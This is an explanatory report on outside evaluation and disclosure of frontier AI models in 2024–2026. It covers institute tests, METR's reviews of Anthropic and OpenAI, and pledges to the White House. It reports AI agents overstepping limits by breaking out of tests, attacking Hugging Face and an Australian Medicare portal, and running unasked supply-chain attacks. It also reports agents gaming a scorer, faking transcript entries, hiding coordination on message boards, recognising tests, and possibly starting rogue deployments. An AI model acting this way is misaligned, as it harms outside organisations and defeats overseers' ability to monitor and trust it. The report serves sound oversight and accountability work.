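The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from November 2024, covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Jailbreaks that were already public got past the safeguards in most of the American institute's tests, and the British testers had similar results. In December the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, this time without a section on safeguards. They found its abilities broadly similar to those of the reference models, except that o1 did better on cyber challenges involving cryptography.

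Both institutes tested the models before release and shared their findings with the developers, who could use them in deciding whether to release a model. The findings became public about four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's. The institutes also warned that their testing time was limited and their findings were preliminary.

### CAISI and the Chinese models

The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That September, CAISI published a detailed report comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models. It found the DeepSeek models weaker on most tests and much easier to jailbreak or hijack. Hijacking means getting an AI agent to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

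Anyone can download the weights of these models, so CAISI didn't need an agreement with the developers, who had no chance to delay or redact its reports. Testers have this independence only when developers release the weights, and access to the weights doesn't show them the developer's internal safeguards or decisions.

CAISI has its own interest in such comparisons. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek report as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The results may well be accurate, and other researchers can repeat many of the tests on the same weights. But an American agency has less reason to publicize the faults of American models, and it needs American developers' cooperation to get access to their unreleased models.

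### Joint exercises between institutes

In November 2024, government institutes from several countries formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has run joint tests on models that were already public. The first was a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. A larger exercise, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Another exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for risks including leaking sensitive information and helping with fraud and cyberattacks.

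The members mainly wanted to find out whether different institutes would get the same result from the same test. Small choices, such as how much randomness to allow in a model's answers or how a translator phrases a request, affected the scores. The published lessons are about method and reveal little about which products are dangerous. They are still useful for disclosure, because governments can't rely on each other's confidential results until they know their tests measure the same thing.

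### The UK institute in 2026

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It tested the model in a cyber range, a simulated company network where the model had to get from a first foothold to full control. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, which no earlier model had managed. AISI noted that the range had no active defenders, so the result doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-protected company.

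AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra covered what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Testers ran a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, using a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

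An increase from 6.3% to 29.2% in the same kind of test is hard to dismiss, although the public version of Astra has the classifiers that AISI's testers switched off. The result came out within four weeks of the model's release even though it was embarrassing for OpenAI, which is good evidence that AISI can publish unwelcome findings about a company it works with. The tests also carry risks. Some of AISI's runs in July 2026 reached the live internet.

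A general weakness of tests like these is that models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. A model that behaves well in a published test may have done so because it recognized the test. Bad behavior is more informative, because a model trying to look good would have avoided it.

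### Tests without a public report

Some tests have been mentioned publicly but have no published report. Anthropic said in June 2024 that the UK institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart, but neither institute published a report. The UK institute also doesn't seem to have published a separate report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it got access to late. In December 2025 it published a summary of trends across more than 30 models it had tested since late 2023. The summary presented most results without naming the model, so dozens of tests contributed to general findings but produced no report that a customer could look up.

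METR also has unpublished reports. During its pilot assessment in early 2026 it wrote a private one for each of the four companies.

Secrecy makes sense while a developer is still fixing its safeguards, but publishing nothing is harder to defend once a model has been on sale for months. An institute could publish a list of the models it has tested, with the date and subject of each test, without revealing anything an attacker could use. Readers would then know how many results were unpublished, and could ask why one model got a report and another did not.

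### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group writing it. The project became the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). This means no single developer or government can redact a passage it dislikes, which is a problem with most outside tests.

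The writers have that freedom because they work from existing scientific evidence and don't test unreleased models or inspect company records. If developers publish only their favorable results, even a careful review will be skewed toward them, and the writers can only warn readers about the missing evidence.

Timing is another limit. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview about two months after the 2026 edition, and METR published its assessment of the four companies later still. A long review by more than 100 people is good for establishing what researchers agree on, but it is too slow to cover a model that a company trained last month.

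### METR's assessment of four companies

Most model reports appear when a company releases a product, but a model can cause harm inside its developer before the public has heard of it. METR therefore designed its Frontier Risk Report as an assessment of the whole company that it could repeat at intervals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had between 16 February and 16 March 2026, including raw chains of thought. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

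METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents had the means to start one, whether they might try, and whether safeguards left them an opportunity. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against being found and shut down. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

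The companies could not approve or veto the final text. They got a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but can't rule out that another left early.

METR acknowledges that it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. These were understandable choices for a first attempt, and METR says it stands by its conclusions. But the lack of comparisons removes much of the pressure that publication could create. If one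 of the four companies had much weaker monitoring than the others, its customers would be unlikely to learn this from the report, and its competitors would get no credit for doing better.

METR has since looked more closely at monitoring in two of the companies. In a project published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research. METR reports that both projects discovered novel vulnerabilities. The companies' own teams had presumably looked for such weaknesses too, so this is fairly direct evidence that outside testers can find weaknesses that internal teams miss.

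### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Both were well qualified to do this because each had the staff, the computing power and a large set of internal tests, and neither depended on the other for income or for its reputation as a tester.

Anthropic examined several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with misuse, while o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on many of its tests. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70% of the time on some tests, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

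A competitor has an interest in finding faults. In this exchange, each company also knew that the other would publish about it, which may have encouraged fairness or just politeness. Anthropic gave o3 credit, which suggests that it did not write its report as advertising. The main limitation was that both companies tested models already on the market. They relaxed some safeguards for each other, but neither gave the other access to its unreleased models or internal records. Developers would be especially reluctant to show those to a rival, so cross-tests are unlikely to replace a neutral outsider.

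### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more often than any other developer's, so these reviews are the best record of what outside review can change. METR's first review, from October 2025, covered a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company. Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public (METR (2025)). But METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and it warned that the process would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

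In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received the later version on 3 March and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public text (METR (2026)).

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants and that its answer options were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do the research alone.

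METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence when a model is on public sale, since someone outside Anthropic would probably have noticed. It would be much weaker evidence if only Anthropic's staff could use the model.

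Because Anthropic had agreed to correct its report, METR published an updated review as well as its original one. METR still recommended the original review, which described the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would not have learned about the report's earlier faults.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off in chats with contractors for eleven months, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this affected 133 million chats.

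METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review on its own authority, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should next time. An outsider chosen by the trust would be somewhat more independent than one chosen by the managers who wrote the report. Mowshowitz also found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main dangers it assessed.

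### The redactions of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The other was the eleven-week assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes the main findings. Since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

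The productivity figure deserves little weight because it comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May also applies to it. The growth in scores is better evidence, although METR measured it with Anthropic's own version of a capabilities index. To judge the claim about causes, readers would need to know what Anthropic's staff and models did differently, but the company removed that kind of detail.

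Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

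The argument about a roadmap is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redaction protects both its lead and the public interest. An outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. That makes the redactions a more serious loss, because other researchers might have interpreted it differently.

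Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had made a broader argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She warned that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and AI companies don't make standardized claims that someone could confirm or refute. An outside reviewer's approval is therefore mainly an expert opinion. To develop better methods, more researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

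Her argument is persuasive for questions like what caused the acceleration at Anthropic, which both METR and the company's own researchers were uncertain about. It is less persuasive for simple matters of fact, such as whether a classifier was on. One trusted person with access can confirm that, and publishing every log would add little.

### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Outside testers usually need a developer's permission to test a model, and they will need it again for the next one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A tester that refuses bad terms may lose its place to one that accepts them. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

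METR tries to stay independent mainly by not taking the companies' money. It is funded by donations, refuses those made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies whose models it tests (METR). METR has acknowledged that the free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research center with some of their staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees.

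Such ties are hard to avoid. The field consists of a few dozen organizations, and people who understand frontier models have often worked at a company that builds them. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who previously worked in the nuclear industry, made this point to NPR. Disclosure lets readers compare a conflict of interest with the tester's record, though it doesn't remove the conflict. METR's record is believable because it includes both leniency and criticism. METR was lenient with the four companies on claims it considered marginal, but it publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate and that the company had understated how fast its research was moving.

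The UK institute doesn't need to win clients, but it also relies on companies for early access to models, and it helps fund METR. The two may agree because both are right, but their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than confirmation from two unconnected sources.

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, has a different conflict of interest. It is much larger than any testing nonprofit and could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. But Anthropic is paying it for the evaluation, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so a damaging report from its evaluators could hurt its sales. NPR found that neither company addressed this in its press release.

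Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. With pooled funding, developers could pay into a common fund and someone else could assign the evaluators. A tester that published a harsh report would then still get work, as long as the developer could not refuse it access.

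## How the AI security incidents of 2026 were disclosed

Outside testers usually work on dates the developer has agreed to. In the summer of 2026, however, several developers and AISI had to explain unplanned events in which AI agents went beyond the limits set for them. The table shows the delay between the start of each event and the day the public could first read about it.

| Incident | Event | Developer or tester knew | Affected party or government told | Public | First to disclose | Delay in days |
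|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 5 |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | — | — | — | By 9 September | Anthropic | — |
| Meta's case | — | — | — | 5 August | — | — |
| Google's case | May | — | — | About 19 September | The press | About 111 to 141 |
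| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister | At least 96 |
| AISI's own test runs | 25–28 July | — | — | 4–5 August | AISI | 10 or 11 |

A dash means that the date is unclear. The Hugging Face and Medicare rows are based on detailed records, while the dates in the other rows are less certain, especially those for Meta and Google. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The breach happened on 18 June in US time, so a count that mixes the two calendars gives 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's warning to the government, instead of the correct 83.

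In Anthropic's first three cases, several Claude models breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported the fourth case in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### Hugging Face published first

Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that a system of autonomous AI agents had entered part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It had already told law enforcement.

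The company had its own log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, so OpenAI was never the only source of evidence.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on its research systems after an alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July.

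One day is fast for an admission like this, but OpenAI would probably have gained little by keeping quiet, because Hugging Face's evidence already pointed to one of its servers.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down 311 storage areas that its agents were using as a message board. The company's first statement, on 21 July, described models breaking out of a test environment but did not mention that they were communicating. OpenAI first disclosed the board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company had called its early findings preliminary and may not yet have understood what the board was for. Still, the omission mattered, because hundreds of agents working together pose a different danger from one model that escapes, and the public did not learn about it for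 another 15 days.

OpenAI's full technical report came out on 26 August and was much franker about what the company had missed:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June staff followed up an alert and linked it to agents that were using an internal server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
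- On 5 July, after that server had failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but some of its staff had known for almost two months that agents were getting around their restrictions. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account and the one most people would read, omits the 27 June episode from its 16-entry timeline.

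### What the outside investigators saw

METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page report on the same day. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

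They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Some of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The investigators almost had to work with far less data. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the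 activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the author of six more. They also learned from the extra material that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. They found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments.

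METR had been willing to publish using the smaller set, as long as it could describe what was missing. This probably strengthened its position, because a report stating that OpenAI had supplied under a third of the relevant activity would have been awkward for the company. OpenAI collected the fuller set after reading a draft that described the gap.

The investigators still had much less access than METR considers necessary for a full inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior and search the training data for similar cases. The investigators at OpenAI had no access to the main model and no mandate to study how its behavior arose in training.

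The investigators' analysis is also weaker because AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did much of the reading. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but their AI agents had produced well over a thousand pages.

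### Where the accounts agree and differ

OpenAI and METR agree that an internal research model carried out most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved used the research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. Both organizations found that the agents were trying to pass their test and had no separate aim of harming Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

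OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that they went there for test solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to make a fake solution pass as a real one. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

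METR's explanation is more troubling because agents that study how to fool the scorer put every test result in doubt, whereas a developer can deal with stolen answers by hiding them better. OpenAI moved some way toward this view in its August account. It still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but it also said that days after finding the right code, many agents were still attacking Hugging Face because of their beliefs about the scorer.

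The two reports also describe the agents' restraint differently. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part or objected to a particular tactic, and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active. METR acknowledges such hesitation but found that it very rarely limited what the agents did. It looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though a few had briefly considered it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but METR's gives a better idea of what was typical.

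### What stayed unpublished

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model had been trained and used, and withheld the name of one of the outside services its agents had exploited.

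METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Those conclusions cover only seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI chose, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the whole affair. METR did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check its claims.

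Several of those claims favor OpenAI. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the setup used in the public ChatGPT can make such behavior over 100 times less likely. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but readers can't tell from its report which of these claims they tested.

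METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It says this influenced some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the online forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

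That comparison is useful because an airline does not choose which weeks a crash investigation covers. But the NTSB has legal powers and decades of experience, and METR had to negotiate for access during an emergency. The investigation was a first attempt, and the public learned far more from it than from the statements OpenAI had made by then.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI handled the breach in Australia much worse. Early on 19 June, an internal agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

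Nobody noticed OpenAI's Medicare breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to search its old records for other incidents, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament in November.

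OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI failed in two ways during the 83 days before the email. For up to 54 of those days it did not know about the breach, which was a monitoring problem. For at least 29 days it knew but did not tell the agency. During those weeks it published its long report on Hugging Face, and in July it had written that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. The Australian government was partly at fault for the last nine days, though a call to a senior official would probably have shortened them.

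On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

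Wanting more facts is a reasonable basis for waiting a few days, since a false alarm wastes a security team's time, but a poor reason to wait four weeks. Services Australia could not close the hole or check for other intruders until it knew the hole existed. Hugging Face had published its notice in July without knowing who had attacked it, and the information was still useful.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the connection. The most obvious difference from the Medicare breach is that Hugging Face already knew about the attack and was looking for the culprit. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting something it could probably have hidden, but this also shows that it was under little pressure to report the breach quickly.

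Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. He also promised that it would search its test records back to November 2025 and monitor the training of new models more closely. An affected organization can check whether it was notified immediately only if it learns from another source when OpenAI discovered the breach. In the Medicare case, a hearing and a senator's request for documents made the dates public.

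### What Australia did next

The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the breach and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behavior, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. He also announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

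UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in *The Guardian*, says that the Australian government will consider six duties for AI companies, including reporting incidents promptly, letting outsiders evaluate models and publishing safety frameworks. The deadline for reporting incidents is still undecided.

OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of local coverage. The article also says that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties under the new rules. That would be sensible, because if a breach will come to light only when the company reports it, punishing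 the breach without rewarding the report gives the company a reason to keep quiet.

### What prompted each disclosure

In the Hugging Face case, the victim forced the disclosure. OpenAI might have found the attack from its own alert three days later, but by then the public knew something had happened and several people were looking for the source.

The same notice led indirectly to the Medicare disclosure. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a search it began after the Hugging Face incident, and then chose to tell Services Australia. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that giving such notice was voluntary, though laws elsewhere now set deadlines for some incidents. Albanese, rather than OpenAI, announced the breach to the public. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that the company would announce it before they were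 ready.

Anthropic disclosed its first three breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta's case became public six days after that. A rival's admission may have prompted both, though the timing does not prove it. Once OpenAI had described what its agents did, every developer that ran similar tests had a reason to search its own logs, and the second company to admit an incident can expect less attention than the first. Google confirmed its case about four months after the event, and only after a press report.

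AISI, a public body with no product to protect, published a report on its own test runs within 11 days of the first run. METR links to the report when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so it was useful to researchers outside the institute. Publishing quickly also puts AISI in a better position to ask developers to do the same.

### The incidents that are missing

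By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations around the world of incidents involving misaligned agents, but the table has only two rows for OpenAI. Many of the other incidents may have been minor, such as an agent logging in with a password that someone had left on a public website, but outsiders can't judge this without a list of them. The Australian row covers only one of at least five federal and state government websites whose data OpenAI's agents accessed.

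What counts as an incident is also unclear. OpenAI's August report says that in late May, during unrelated research, its agents used exposed credentials to set up a page on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The May event could have had its own row in the table, but the 37-page report covers it in one paragraph.

The missing cases make the delays hard to compare. The average delay in the table could rise because developers search further back and report what they find, which would be an improvement. A developer that never searches its old records would have no long delays and might not appear in the table. Few companies would pay for a search as large as OpenAI's unless they expected someone else to find their mistakes first. That search covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000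 a day, according to Information Age.

A company's statement that it has found no incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly it searched. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving the country's government websites, which is reassuring only if it searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did. Developers could make such statements much more informative by publishing how many incidents they have found, which months they have searched and what share of their agents' records they have examined. Publishing this information would not help attackers or require naming victims.

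## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Several of the companies whose agents broke into outside systems had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models for dangerous cyber abilities. In September 2026, after those incidents, the leaders of six companies signed a second pledge there with President Trump. The 2023 pledge, which the Biden administration negotiated, included one promise to publish information, but the 2026 pledge includes none.

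### The eight commitments of 2023

Companies joined the first pledge in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, which the White House (2024) announced on the 26th.

All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments. The last column of the table shows how well they did on average in the most detailed study of the pledge, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

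| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red teaming | Test models, with outside experts as well as staff, for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Work toward telling other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | Limit access to unreleased weights and watch for threats from insiders | 17% or 23% |
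| 4. Reports from outsiders | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and build tools that recognize them | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish what models can and can't do, what they are suitable for, and how they did in safety tests | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Support safety research, privacy, child protection and trust and safety teams | 55% |
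| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI | 35% |

Only the commitment on public reporting promised publication, so a company could keep the other seven in full without telling the public how. Even the reporting commitment required companies to publish tests of dangerous abilities only as far as this was "responsible".

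The scope clause narrowed the pledge further by limiting the July 2023 commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. The pledge therefore covered no model then on sale, and a company whose next model only equaled GPT-4 could argue that it did not have to publish a report. For the September round, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This made the pledge more meaningful for the new signatories, since few of them seemed likely to overtake GPT-4 soon.

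The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the pledge, and applied them to 16 companies, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not use press reports, leaks or outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

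Two researchers who had studied the pledge closely scored every yes-or-no indicator independently, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute the disagreements largely to the pledge's vague wording and to differences in how much detail companies published.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

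These six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership in the forum could itself earn a company two points for sharing information, worth about seven percentage points, but that leaves most of the difference unexplained. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%.

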